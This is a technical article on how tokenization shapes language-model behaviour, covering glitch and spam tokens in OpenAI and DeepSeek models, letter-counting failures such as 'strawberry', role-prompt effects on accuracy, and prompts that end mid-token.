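In the first row, gpt-oss-20b recognized the phrase every time, gpt-oss-120b only once, and GPT-5 mini and nano never. Size doesn't explain this, because gpt-oss-120b is about six times as large as gpt-oss-20b and came out on the same day. The smaller gpt-oss model also did better in the second row. No simple ranking of the models fits the last two rows either. GPT-5 mini always recognized "hot, only quality here" and gpt-oss-120b never did, but with 久久综合网 GPT-5 mini got one answer right and gpt-oss-120b got all four.

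Each model had only four tries per token, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between models. The published table has 49 rows, and five models make ten pairs, which gives 490 comparisons. In about 20 of them, one model was right four times and the other never. If all five models had the same probability p of success on a given token, a pair would split this way with probability 2p⁴(1 − p)⁴, which is at most 1/128, so we would expect fewer than four such splits. Individual rows are still unreliable. One phrase appears twice in the table, and GPT-5 got two or three answers right in one row and none in the other. This may be chance, or one of the two tokens may begin with a space that the table doesn't show.

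All five models recognized the token 铁血网, a Chinese website for military enthusiasts, on every try, and all five failed every time on eleven of the rows. The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on text containing the recognized phrases, and suggested GitHub as one source, because some code projects there contain spam and others contain lists of phrases to block. Phrases with more search hits on GitHub tended to get more correct answers (Spearman's ρ = 0.448), but a phrase that is common on GitHub may be common everywhere.

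This complicates the usual explanation, that developers remove the spam after building the tokenizer and never train the network on it. Zhang and colleagues propose that the spam stayed in the pre-training data and was missing only from later stages. They noticed that models often responded to one spam token with another, as if the network had learned that such phrases occur together. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation, and each may be true of different phrases.

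### What a long embedding can and cannot show

The glitch tokens' input embeddings lay close to the mean of all embeddings in GPT-J, but far from it in the largest GPT-2 model. The odd tokens in gpt-oss also lie far from the mean, because their embeddings have high norms. An embedding e is at least ‖e‖ − ‖m‖ away from the mean m, so it must lie far from m if its norm is much larger than that of m.

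If gpt-oss had never received these tokens in training, weight decay should have shrunk their rows to about the length of the reserved entries. They are about a hundred times longer, so training probably moved them. Readers of the study objected that this reasoning depends on how OpenAI set up the training. It assumes that weight decay acted on the embeddings directly and that the model has separate input and output tables. The second assumption is correct, because one table needs 201,088 × 2,880 numbers, about 579 million, and OpenAI gives 1.16 billion for input and output embeddings together. The first can't be checked from OpenAI's account of the training, which mentions neither weight decay nor the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes.

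Another objection was that many influences affect a norm, so experiments would have to separate them before anyone could infer a token's history from it. One influence is the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each change by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. When a token has been absent for a long time, this estimate is close to zero, and a single appearance can move the token's row much farther than one ordinary step moves the row of a common word. A rare token could get a long vector this way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the longest output embeddings in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

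The network's design also weakens the link between an embedding's length and how much the model learned about the token. Before each attention layer, gpt-oss divides its vectors by their root mean square, so doubling an embedding would leave the input to the first attention layer unchanged. Length has an effect only later, when the network adds each layer's output to the original vector, because the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less.

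*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* scored every token in gpt-oss-120b by how strongly its output embedding extends along the output table's main directions. The average score was 9.95, but a dense group of Chinese lottery tokens scored about 0.87, barely above the reserved entries at 0.63. Spam of the same kind thus has some of the longest vectors in the input table and some of the lowest scores in the output table. A model could then read such a phrase fairly well and still be unable to write it. That would fit GPT-5's treatment of the Abkhaz word, although GPT-5's own tables may differ.

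Norms also predict little about behavior within the group. 这里只有精品 ("only quality here") has a norm of 212.4, and four of the five models recognized it every time. 彩娱乐彩票, a lottery brand, has a norm of 207.7, and none of the five ever recognized it. The high norms were useful for finding candidates, but the translation test is better evidence of which phrases a model has learned.

### DeepSeek-V3 and r1

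The OpenAI models differ in so many ways that the translation test can't show which stage of training caused the different results. DeepSeek's V3 and r1 are more alike, because they share a vocabulary and a base model. DeepSeek trained r1 further to reason at length before it answers.

The tests in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* began with V3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The tester removed tokens with nonstandard characters, including most of the Chinese tokens, which left 70,698. The tester then gave V3 each remaining token under two system prompts, one with instructions to repeat the requested string and nothing else, and the other with instructions to say the string exactly as written. The tester discarded trivial differences, such as added spaces, and sorted the remaining failures by hand.

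The method missed some tokens because both prompts put the string in quotation marks, which can change how the tokenizer splits it. A reader pointed out that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is one token alone but becomes several after a quotation mark. Only V3 went through the full search. For r1, the tester assumed the same tokens would be anomalous and tried a selection by hand, so there are no failure rates to compare.

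Within these limits, the two models mostly had trouble with the same tokens but reacted differently. V3 read "asarangang", a fragment of a word in Cebuano, a Philippine language, as "Angstrom", "angle" or some other word beginning with "a". When r1 received the fragment alone, it answered an invented question about the humanities, and with most of the English glitch tokens it answered one about arithmetic. It also sometimes took "Nameeee" for the marker that ends its reasoning, and broke off its reasoning. V3 does not use that marker, and "Nameeee" behaved like an ordinary token in that model.

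DeepSeek's later training probably accounts for these differences, since the vocabulary and the base model are the same. The way the chat service presents text to each model may also contribute. Some of r1's oddities are unrelated to single tokens. A reader found that it also invents readings for "lcmriday", a made-up string of three tokens.

Several of the tokens took their meaning from the surrounding text. DeepSeek wrote about John McCain or John the Baptist when asked who "John Nameeee" was, and it sometimes read "Nameeee plus Nameeee" as "one plus one". The tester also used context to get r1 to recognize the end-of-reasoning marker, which it normally misreads. If V3 had discussed the marker earlier in the conversation, r1 recognized it, and then got stuck in a loop of trying to end its reasoning.

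A persona prompt is also part of the context, so it could well affect which name or number the model substitutes for "Nameeee". Context can sometimes even lead a model to the right reading, as it did with the marker. But in that case the earlier text was about the marker itself, and a description of a pirate or a proofreader would contain no such clue.

### Two kinds of cause

Glitch tokens depend on both the vocabulary and the weights. The vocabulary determines whether a string reaches the network as a single token, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 4 handle the spam phrases because their tokenizers split them up. If the string does arrive as one token, whether the network fails and what it then writes depend on what its weights have learned about that token. The networks that share GPT-2's vocabulary also responded differently from one another to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

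Trouble with o200k's spam phrases suggests that a model uses o200k. In 2025, users linked Quasar Alpha, a model released without its maker's name, to OpenAI this way. Such trouble does not show which model it is, because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and gpt-oss all have it. The translation test suggests that the models could be distinguished by which phrases each one recognizes, but this pattern is specific to one set of weights and may change with the next round of training.

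Zhang and colleagues used one fixed request for each task, and the translation test covered only one task, so neither experiment shows how much a persona can change the reply.

### OpenAI's models of 2026

No systematic test of these tokens on OpenAI's 2026 models seems to have been published. There are only bug reports, and most describe a different fault, in which models write spam phrases that were not in the prompt.

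Early in the year, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported gambling phrases in the code and messages of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*. The phrases appeared where the agent should have called a tool, such as one to edit a file. Another user had the same problem with GPT-5.3-Codex in long sessions, but not with the 5.2 version on the same task. *Is ChatGPT hacked?* describes GPT-5.2 writing lottery slogans in place of a tool call. ChatGPT then treated its own output as gibberish, while Google's Gemini translated it easily. The fault did not return after the developer who reported it removed two settings that restricted tool calls. Another developer, who ran a medical phone service on GPT-5.2, found spam words and other stray tokens after the model's commands, but never saw this with GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4.1 also uses o200k, the vocabulary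 alone can't be responsible.

From August, the phrases also appeared in ChatGPT's conversation titles. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and expected a later model update to solve it. The article's own preliminary explanation is that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to stop, continues with gibberish, and often produces spam because o200k contains so much of it.

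The weak output embeddings in gpt-oss suggest a more specific mechanism, if the newer models have them too. A token's score is the dot product of its output embedding and the network's final hidden state, so a token with an almost-zero embedding scores near zero whatever the hidden state is. Normally the right continuation scores far higher. But if a failed tool call or a missing stop leaves the network in an unusual state where every ordinary token scores around −5, a spam token scoring zero is about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as any one of them. This idea is untested. It predicts that reserved tokens should appear in the output at the same points.

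The reports come from a programming agent, a phone service and a title writer, so the fault occurs in more than one role. But nobody has compared different roles on the same task. Some reports may also be very weak evidence. In October, AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* followed up a viral claim that the Russian word for a kind of malformed vertebra made ChatGPT produce three screens of nonsense. When the reporter tried the word, ChatGPT translated it normally.

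## Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Most people will never type a glitch token, but the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" contains only common words, and even the largest models used to answer two. The usual explanation is again the tokenizer. If it is right, all of a model's personas should share this limit, because no persona changes the tokens of the user's text. But in one experiment, a role prompt more than tripled a model's accuracy on a task about letters.

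### Three tokens and ten letters

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives three numbers and none of the letters, as with "car" in the toy vocabulary. To answer "3" straight away, it must have learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and it must add these counts in its layers before replying.

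Small changes to the text change how it is split into tokens. After an opening bracket, the first token of "strawberry" is "(str". In capitals after an apostrophe, the word becomes five tokens, "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY". Rabe and colleagues counted 22 different tokens in a short list of such variants, not including plurals and misspellings. GPT-4's vocabulary has eleven entries for "apple", which differ in capitalization and neighboring characters. The network has to learn the spelling of each entry separately, because two tokens with almost the same letters start out with unrelated embeddings.

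### How networks learn to spell anyway

This variety also helps the network learn about letters. Kaushal and Mahowald showed in 2022 that a small classifier could detect individual letters in a token's embedding. According to *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), they traced this ability to the different ways a tokenizer splits related strings. For example, "Strawberry" and "strawberry" occur in similar sentences, but one begins with the token "Str" and the other with "str". A network predicts text better if it learns that the two belong together, and across thousands of such pairs it learns a lot about letters. Also in 2022, Itzhak and Levy found that up to a third of the vocabulary of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early language model, could be spelled from the embeddings alone.

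Larger models can spell most common tokens when they write the letters in order. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three examples of the form "hello : h e l l o", then a token of at least five letters to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and became less accurate further into the word.

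To find where the network stores this knowledge, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal vectors. Using the embedding alone, probes identified the first letter in over 80% of cases for three of the models, but they did worse with each later letter. They then tested probes on the network's internal state as it spelled a word. For the third letter of "token", they used the state after the text "token: to", where the model should write "k" next. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose sharply, a little before the halfway point in LLaMA3-8B, until the probes could identify almost every letter. So the network seems to work out most letters as it writes them.

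In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a network stores about a word from what it works out in response to a question. They placed words in plain statements, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and trained probes on the word's own tokens. In all 16 models they tested, the probes predicted the first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than guesses based on the word's length and similar clues. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding, and larger models did not reliably store more of it.

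When the prompt did ask about a letter, a second signal appeared at the position where the model was about to answer. It came mostly from the later half of the network and grew with model size. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the answer position held less readable information about the last letter than the word's own tokens did, but in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it held more.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the embedding contains because they measure different things. The 70% is a share of what the probes could read at the word, which was incomplete. It may also be inflated, because Acharya and colleagues kept the test words out of the training data but not their tokens. If two words end in the token "berry", a probe can learn from one that the other ends in "y" without any general knowledge of spelling.

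### Is the tokenizer the cause?

If tokenization causes the errors, we might expect them to depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. Uzan and Pinter built the CharBench benchmark to test this. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a public collection of text and used them in four kinds of question: how often a given character occurs, how many different characters there are, where a given character first occurs, and where it last occurs. They asked seven models these questions and told them to reply with only the final number.

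On average, the models counted a given character correctly in 77.3% of cases and the number of distinct characters in 48.0%. They found the first occurrence of a character in 43.6% of cases and the last in 32.4%. Counting a given character, as in the "strawberry" question, was thus the easiest of the four tasks. GPT-4o had the best scores, with 89.5% for counting a character and 63.1% for finding the last occurrence.

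Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly various properties of a string correlate with a correct answer. A correlation of −1 would mean the property perfectly predicts errors, and 0 would mean it has no linear relation to them.

| Property | Counting, seven models | Counting, GPT-4o | First position, seven models | First position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the string | −0.209 | −0.099 | −0.185 | −0.136 |
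| The correct answer itself | −0.307 | −0.340 | −0.306 | −0.170 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Characters per token | −0.136 | −0.083 | −0.160 | −0.158 |
| Length of the token with the character | – | – | −0.230 | −0.245 |

The number of tokens hardly matters for counting. Models make more mistakes when the character occurs more often, and they tend to undercount. For finding a character's position, the best predictor of GPT-4o's accuracy is the length of the token that contains the character, with a correlation of −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last. The model has to combine the lengths of the earlier tokens with the character's place inside its own token, and a longer token has more places where the character could be. Counting from zero, the last r of "strawberry" is at position 8, because it comes after three letters in "str", two in "aw",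 and three in "berry". The effect is modest, since squaring either correlation shows that token length is associated with less than 7% of the variance.

The tokenizer may still contribute to these errors. Every model received every string in CharBench as tokens, so the correlations only compare different ways of splitting words and can't show how the same model would do if it received letters. But the results do show that a good part of the problem lies in the weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini receive the same tokens for the same question, yet GPT-4o mini found the last position in only 27.1% of cases, 36 percentage points fewer than GPT-4o.

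A more direct test is to give the model the letters. Two groups did this by inserting special characters into words so that each letter became a separate token. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) concluded that tokenization was crucial, while Xu and Ma (2025) concluded that it mattered little. Uzan and Pinter, who review both studies, object that the added characters make the text longer and unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail because of the format.

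Rabe and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the text and its tokens alone and adding the spelling to the embeddings. Each possible byte gets a vector of its own, and a token's spelling vector is the sum of the vectors for its first 16 bytes:

e_chars = (1/α) · Σ R_i(e_b(i))

Here e_b(i) is the vector of the i-th byte, R_i rotates it by an amount that depends on its position, and α keeps the result at a suitable length. The network receives the average of the resulting vector and the ordinary embedding. Each of the two r's in "berry" adds to the sum, which gives the network something close to a count.

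The researchers trained pairs of models with and without this change on the same data in the same order. In the largest pair, with about 900 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. The ordinary model counted 2 r's in "strawberry", and the modified one counted 3. Lack of access to the letters was evidently part of the problem. But the modified model still got nearly three counts in four wrong, and neither model could reverse a word. Both wrote it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". Much larger models might make better use of the letters, but nobody has trained one this way.

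### The case against the counting step

Another explanation is that networks represent the letters but cannot turn them into a number. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on completing sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Across the 10,000 prompts, the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so random guessing would score 33%. The models did little better, and versions post-trained as assistants reached around 40%.

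Most of the models were not really counting. The Gemma and Qwen base models answered "1" almost every time, and the LLaMA models chose each of the three numbers about equally often. Answering "1" by default may also explain why models do so much better on CharBench. Uzan and Pinter balanced their strings by length, but they do not report balancing them by answer. A letter usually occurs only once in a short word, so a model that always answers "1" would often be right but would fail on words where the letter repeats.

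Yet in most layers, probes on the word's last token recovered the right count over 80% of the time, including for words the model got wrong. Probes at the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear, were somewhat less accurate. Datta and colleagues conclude that the network computes the count and that its last layers then suppress it in favor of a default answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the default answer's probability by about 30 percentage points.

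There are two reasons for caution. First, they measured suppression as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. Because they used only prompts that the model had answered wrongly, this difference is bound to be positive by the last layer. A rise toward the end shows where the wrong answer takes over, but not that the network was about to give the right one.

Second, the probes may have relied on clues other than the letters. A word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times, so a probe that can detect length can guess the count fairly well. Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks because they thought that keeping test words out of the training data was enough. Acharya and colleagues found this problem in their own counting data, where length alone predicted the answer in 43.9% of cases, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most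 common answer. Only 2 of their 16 models held more information than such clues provided. They then rebuilt the task so that length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer gave the answer away. On the rebuilt task, probes beat the remaining clues in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 points.

These networks therefore contain some knowledge of the count, though 80% probably overstates how much. On the rebuilt task, the probes were 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers at every model size. Part of that gap arises because the probes learned from hundreds of labeled examples, while the models had only three. Acharya and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Venkatesh in which a late part of a network overwrites a correct count of repeated tokens. Counting whole tokens doesn't require spelling, so counting can fail for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer.

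These experiments show that the tokenizer is a partial cause of the miscounts. It removes the letters from the input, so the network must recover them from memory. Small networks then have trouble counting the letters, even when much of the information about them is present.

### A role prompt that raised accuracy

The best evidence on personas comes from a related task, in which a model has to join the last letters of several names. For "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" the answer is "sann". The tokenizer hides these letters too. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 500 such questions, asked in several ways.

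| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.8% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 53.2% |
| Worked examples, then the question | 74.2% |
| A role as a teacher, then the question | 84.2% |

The role prompt told the model that it was an excellent teacher showing students how to make a new word from the last letters of several words. The researchers then added a reply, chosen from several samples, in which the model accepted the role, and asked the question. The model answered at temperature 0, so the differences do not come from random sampling.

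Their explanation is that the role leads the model to work step by step without being told to. When given the question alone, the model usually answered at once. For the four names above, it wrote "saznln". With "Let's think step by step", it first listed the last letters in a single row as "s a n n n", one too many, and then joined all five. When given the role of a teacher, it wrote a numbered list with one name and one letter on each line and joined the letters correctly.

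A moderate gain in accuracy on each letter can raise the score for whole answers by 60 points, so the role need not have given the model a new ability. If all questions had four names and errors on each letter were independent, 23.8% would correspond to about 70% accuracy per letter (0.70⁴ ≈ 0.24), and 84.2% to about 96%. The model would already have been getting most letters right without the role. Real errors are not independent, as the six letters of "saznln" show, so these per-letter figures are only rough estimates.

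The results on other tasks fit the explanation fairly well. Without a special prompt, ChatGPT rarely wrote out intermediate steps on three of the twelve tests: this one, a test about flipped coins and a test about people exchanging objects. The role prompt raised accuracy most on these three, by 29 to 60 points. Where the model already worked in steps, the gains were around 10 points at most, and two easy arithmetic tests showed none. However, the researchers only give examples of the role prompt leading the model to write out steps, and do not report how many replies contained them. On the coin and object tests, the plain instruction to think step by step worked better than the role prompt.

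It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the persona. The teacher's prompt describes the task, so it may help by explaining what to do. When the researchers left out the model's acceptance of the role, accuracy was 60.8%. Replacing it with bland offers of help that did not mention teaching or letters raised accuracy to between 69.4% and 75.6%. The researchers think that any exchange of turns draws the model further into the role, but something about the format could equally be responsible.

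They did compare characters on arithmetic. On AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice problems, the model scored 53.5% with no role and 63.8% as a math teacher. It scored 59.8% as a police officer or a farmer, although neither has special skill in algebra. As a careless student it scored 51.6%, and as a "math rookie" 45.3%. With so few problems, chance can shift a score by about 3 points, so the gap between the police officer and the teacher may be due to chance. The rookie's prompt included an instruction to make mistakes, so its low score resembles that of the dunce described earlier.

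The same teacher prompt had a much smaller effect on other models, raising Llama 2 70B from 18.8% to 25.8% and Vicuna-33B from 2.2% to 5.2%. A role can only bring out spelling that the network has learned, and a model that gets most letters wrong gains little from writing them on separate lines.

These tests do not show whether a persona improves the network's processing of the word itself. Acharya and colleagues come closest to testing this, by comparing how accurately probes could read a word's letters from the network when the question came before the word and when it came after. An arbitrary change to the opening words, from "The word" to "In the word", shifted the probes' accuracy by 2 to 5 points, and putting the question first had no measurable effect beyond that. If a direct question about a word's letters does not change how the network encodes the word, a description of a teacher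 probably won't either.

The persona could still affect the later signal at the answer position, which depends strongly on the prompt. About 70% of the signal for the last letter appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, and asking about another feature of the word contributed almost nothing. Acharya and colleagues did not test personas or step-by-step answers.

### Writing the letters out

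Step-by-step work helps because everything a model writes becomes part of its next input. The user's "strawberry" stays encoded as "str", "aw" and "berry", but if the model writes the word with spaces between the letters, each letter gets its own token. A persona that prefers to explain things carefully thus gives the network a second, more useful encoding of the same word.

Suppose the model writes each letter followed by the number of r's so far:

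s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

To answer directly, the network would have to recall how many r's each of the three tokens contains and add the numbers in a single pass. Here it needs two much simpler operations. It first produces the next letter, using the earlier ones to find its place in the word. This is the task on which LLaMA3-8B got 94% of tokens entirely right. It then copies the last number, or adds one if the new letter is an r. Because r and b are separate tokens, the network can tell them apart without using the spelling of any longer token. The total is in the text, so the network does not have to keep it in its internal state, and the last number written is the answer.

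If the model just repeats "strawberry", it produces the same three tokens and gains nothing. When it spells the word out, separators between the letters stop them from merging into larger tokens.

Every extra step is also another chance for error. If the model gets each of the ten steps right 99% of the time, it gets the whole sequence right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). At 99.9% per step, that rises to 99%. When the spelling is wrong, even a perfect count gives the wrong answer, as happened with the surplus "n" in "s a n n n". One remedy is to sample several replies and take the most common answer. With ten replies per question, accuracy on the last-letter task rose from 53.2% to 88.6% for the step-by-step instruction and from 84.2% to 92.0% for the teacher role, which cut the role's advantage from 31.0 percentage points to 3.4.

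This workaround fails for tokens whose spelling the network never learned, including the glitch tokens described earlier. A model that can run programs can instead write a line of code that counts the r's in "strawberry". It only needs to copy the word's three tokens into the code. The tokenizer turns the output back into text, the program counts the characters in that text, and the result returns to the network as a number. A model could use this method without knowing any of the word's letters, as long as it can repeat the word.

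### Where models stand in 2026

The original question no longer reveals much. In tests from November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly but could still get slight variations wrong. Google's Gemini answered incorrectly when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in brackets. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 also failed on some variants, and made-up or misspelled words caused errors too. In January 2026 the researchers collected replies that they took as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. A model that has memorized "three" for this one word would give the wrong count when someone adds a fourth r.

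The researchers selected these few examples and published them as screenshots, so they show that errors still occurred but not how often. The examples also predate the strongest models of 2026, for which no comparable tests seem to have been published.

There are better figures for smaller open models that answer directly. *GlitchPatch* tested every entry in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of 11.86% of them, compared with 17.17% for the older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Vocabularies contain many fragments and rare strings, so these shares probably overstate the errors on ordinary words. On the easier task of naming the last letter of a common word, the largest models that Acharya and colleagues examined, with up to 14 billion parameters, were almost as reliable as the probes,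 which were right at least 99% of the time.

Many current models reason in text without being asked before they answer. This makes a role prompt less useful than it was in 2023, because the default assistant can already write out the letters. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word, or giving it a code interpreter, reduces these errors somewhat. A fair comparison of models or personas therefore has to state which of these aids were available.

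### Testing miscounting as a signature

Letter errors do not make a good signature because a prompt can change them too easily. A property that belongs to the network should stay fairly stable whatever the character. I applied the measure introduced earlier to the last-letter results for three models (gpt-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna-33B) under two conditions (no role and teacher). By this rough calculation, about 58% of the variance in accuracy lies between models and 19% between conditions. The remaining 23% arises because the role helped one model far more than the others. In gpt-3.5-turbo, a prompt reduced failures from 76.2% of answers to 15.8%.

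The other problem is that so many models make the same kind of mistake. All seven models in CharBench miscounted more than a tenth of the time, and they came from four developers with different tokenizers. A speaker who gets the strawberry question wrong is probably a language model that answered without writing the letters out, but the mistake is little help in identifying which model it is.

The particular words a model fails on might be more distinctive. Uzan and Pinter compared each pair of models by dividing the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This overlap was negligible for counting a character. For the last position, it was substantial except with GPT-4o. But these figures partly follow from how often the models fail. GPT-4o missed 10.5% of the counting questions and GPT-4o mini 17.5%, so if their errors were unrelated, the overlap would be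 only about 7%. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each missed 79% of the last positions, so unrelated errors would overlap by 66%. To use such patterns to tell models apart, researchers would need to show that the patterns differ by more than failure rates alone would produce, and that they persist when the wording of the question changes.

Letter-counting failures are probably most stable across personas when a model must answer with a bare number, as in CharBench, because the persona cannot help by spelling out the word. An experiment could test this by asking several personas to count letters, first with a bare number and then with as much text as they like. If a teacher persona does better than a pirate persona only when both can write freely, the advantage comes from writing out the letters. If the teacher also does better with a bare number, the persona must be affecting how the network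 recalls or adds up the letters. The test words should include some with repeated letters, to detect a habit of answering "1", and some invented words, to rule out memorized answers such as "three" for "strawberry".

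## Trailing spaces, half-finished words and unusual splits

In the strawberry question, the tokenizer splits an ordinary word in the usual way. A network can also receive text split in ways the tokenizer would not normally produce. This happens by accident when a prompt stops in the middle of a word, and on purpose when researchers replace the canonical tokenization with another. An unusual split does not change the text, so it shows how much a model's behavior depends on the tokens alone.

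### A prompt that stops mid-word

In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who types "Hello wor" into OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The tokenizer splits this into "Hello" (token 9906) and " wor" (4191), so the obvious continuation is "ld" (509).

| Prompt | Tokens | Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 9906 | " world" | 0.03 |
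| Hello wor | 9906, 4191 | "ld" | 0.0005 |

The second prompt contains more of the phrase, but the model gives the rest of the phrase a probability 60 times lower. The tokenizer always encodes " world" as a single token, so 4191 followed by 509 never occurred in training. The token " wor" was a reliable sign there that the word was not "world". If the system always picks the most probable token, it writes "l" and then a comma.

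A space at the end of a prompt causes the same trouble. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so " world" includes its space. If the user types "Hello" and a space, the space becomes a separate token and the model has to continue with "world" without its usual space, a sequence that is rare in training. This is why users often hear that they shouldn't end a prompt with a space.

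*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) turns this into a general test. Suppose that after "In the kingdom of the blind, the", a model gives " one" a thousand times the probability of " ills". If the user also types the space, "one" should still be a thousand times as probable as "ills". If the ratio changes, the system has a boundary problem.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Llama 3.2 1B. After "natural language", the model gave the single token " processing" a probability of 0.788. It gave the pieces " process" and "in" a joint probability of 0.0000135, and "g" after them a probability of only 0.002. The single token is therefore about 30 million times as probable as the three pieces, although both spell the same word. If a user has already typed "processin", only the last probability matters,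 but the model still has only a 1 in 500 chance of adding the correct "g".

### Adding up the tokenizations

If T(x) is the set of all token sequences that decode to a text x, the probability of the text is

P(x) = Σ_{t ∈ T(x)} P(t)

A text of n characters can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, or 512 for "strawberry", but a model normally receives only one. For a finished text this matters little, because a trained network gives sequences that the tokenizer never produces very low probabilities. For an unfinished text, the sum must also include tokens that run past its end. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, call the relevant sequences cover encodings. These are canonical sequences that contain the whole text and whose last token reaches or passes its end. The probability that a text begins with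 x is

P(x…) = Σ_{t ∈ cover(x)} P(t)

The toy corpus from the beginning shows the difference. Eight of its twelve words begin with "ca". The only cover encoding of "ca" is token 6, "car", which has a probability of 8/12, so the next letter is always r. But the tokenizer encodes the prompt "ca" as tokens 1, 2 (c-a), a sequence that never occurs in the corpus, so the network has learned nothing about what follows it. The prompt "ar" becomes token 5, a leftover that the corpus no longer contains, so an unfinished word can produce an under-trained token by accident.

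For "Hello wor", the cover encodings end in " world", " work", " worry" and other tokens that begin with " wor". Suppose " world" has a probability of 0.03 after "Hello" and the rest have a combined probability of 0.002 (an invented figure). Then "ld" should follow "Hello wor" with a probability of 0.03 / 0.032, or about 94%, instead of the 0.05% the model gives it.

### Token healing and exact sampling

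Token healing is the simpler repair. The software removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, but only among tokens consistent with the removed text. For "Hello wor" it removes " wor", and the model can then choose " world". Removing one token isn't always enough, though. A prompt that ends in " processin" has " process" and "in" as its last two tokens. If the software removes "in", the model can write "ing", but the tokenizer also never produces " process" followed by "ing".

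Exact methods calculate the sum over cover encodings. Phan and colleagues search backward from the end of the prompt for tokens that begin with its last few characters. They encode the rest of the prompt normally and discard combinations that the tokenizer would never produce. They then use the remaining sequences to calculate the probability of each possible next byte. They report an 18% improvement on tests in which a model fills a gap in code, and better results than token healing.

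Hayase and colleagues reduced the computation this takes with a method called ByteSampler, which keeps the possible sequences in a tree. A BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens in it is canonical, so the program can discard non-canonical branches by checking one pair at a time. On average, it processes only 0.72 more tokens per prompt than ordinary encoding. Once the model has chosen a branch, it can continue generating text normally.

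Exact methods restore the probabilities over text that the network learned, except for the small amount it wrongly assigns to impossible sequences. Because these methods don't change any weights, the network must already have learned the right continuation of a half-finished word. With a glitch token, by contrast, the network lacks information about the token itself.

### Ordinary prompts and chat formats

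In English, a user can avoid the problem by ending the prompt after a complete word. This doesn't always work in other languages or in code. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. For example, 是一个 ("is a") can be one token even though 是 ("is") is a word on its own. In German, one tokenizer splits the compound "Eigelb" (egg yolk) into "E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that ends after "Ei" (egg) stops inside a token. In Python, a closing bracket and a colon often form a single token.

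The researchers measured the effect by giving models a complete sentence or piece of code, asking for an exact copy, and supplying the beginning of that copy. The supplied text ended either at a token boundary or slightly later, at a word or punctuation boundary inside a token. The table shows the percentage of copies that Qwen3-32B continued correctly.

| | Ends at a token boundary | Ends inside a token | Inside, with token healing | Inside, with ByteSampler |
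|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9 | 15.4 | 99.1 | 100 |
| German | 89.5 | 16.4 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Code | 88.5 | 5.1 | 94.1 | 100 |

The low scores apply only to prompts chosen because they end inside a token, and some answers were marked wrong only because they left out a small word or used a synonym. Still, the task was only to copy text already in the prompt. Larger models did no better and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, and so assign a lower probability to the correct continuation.

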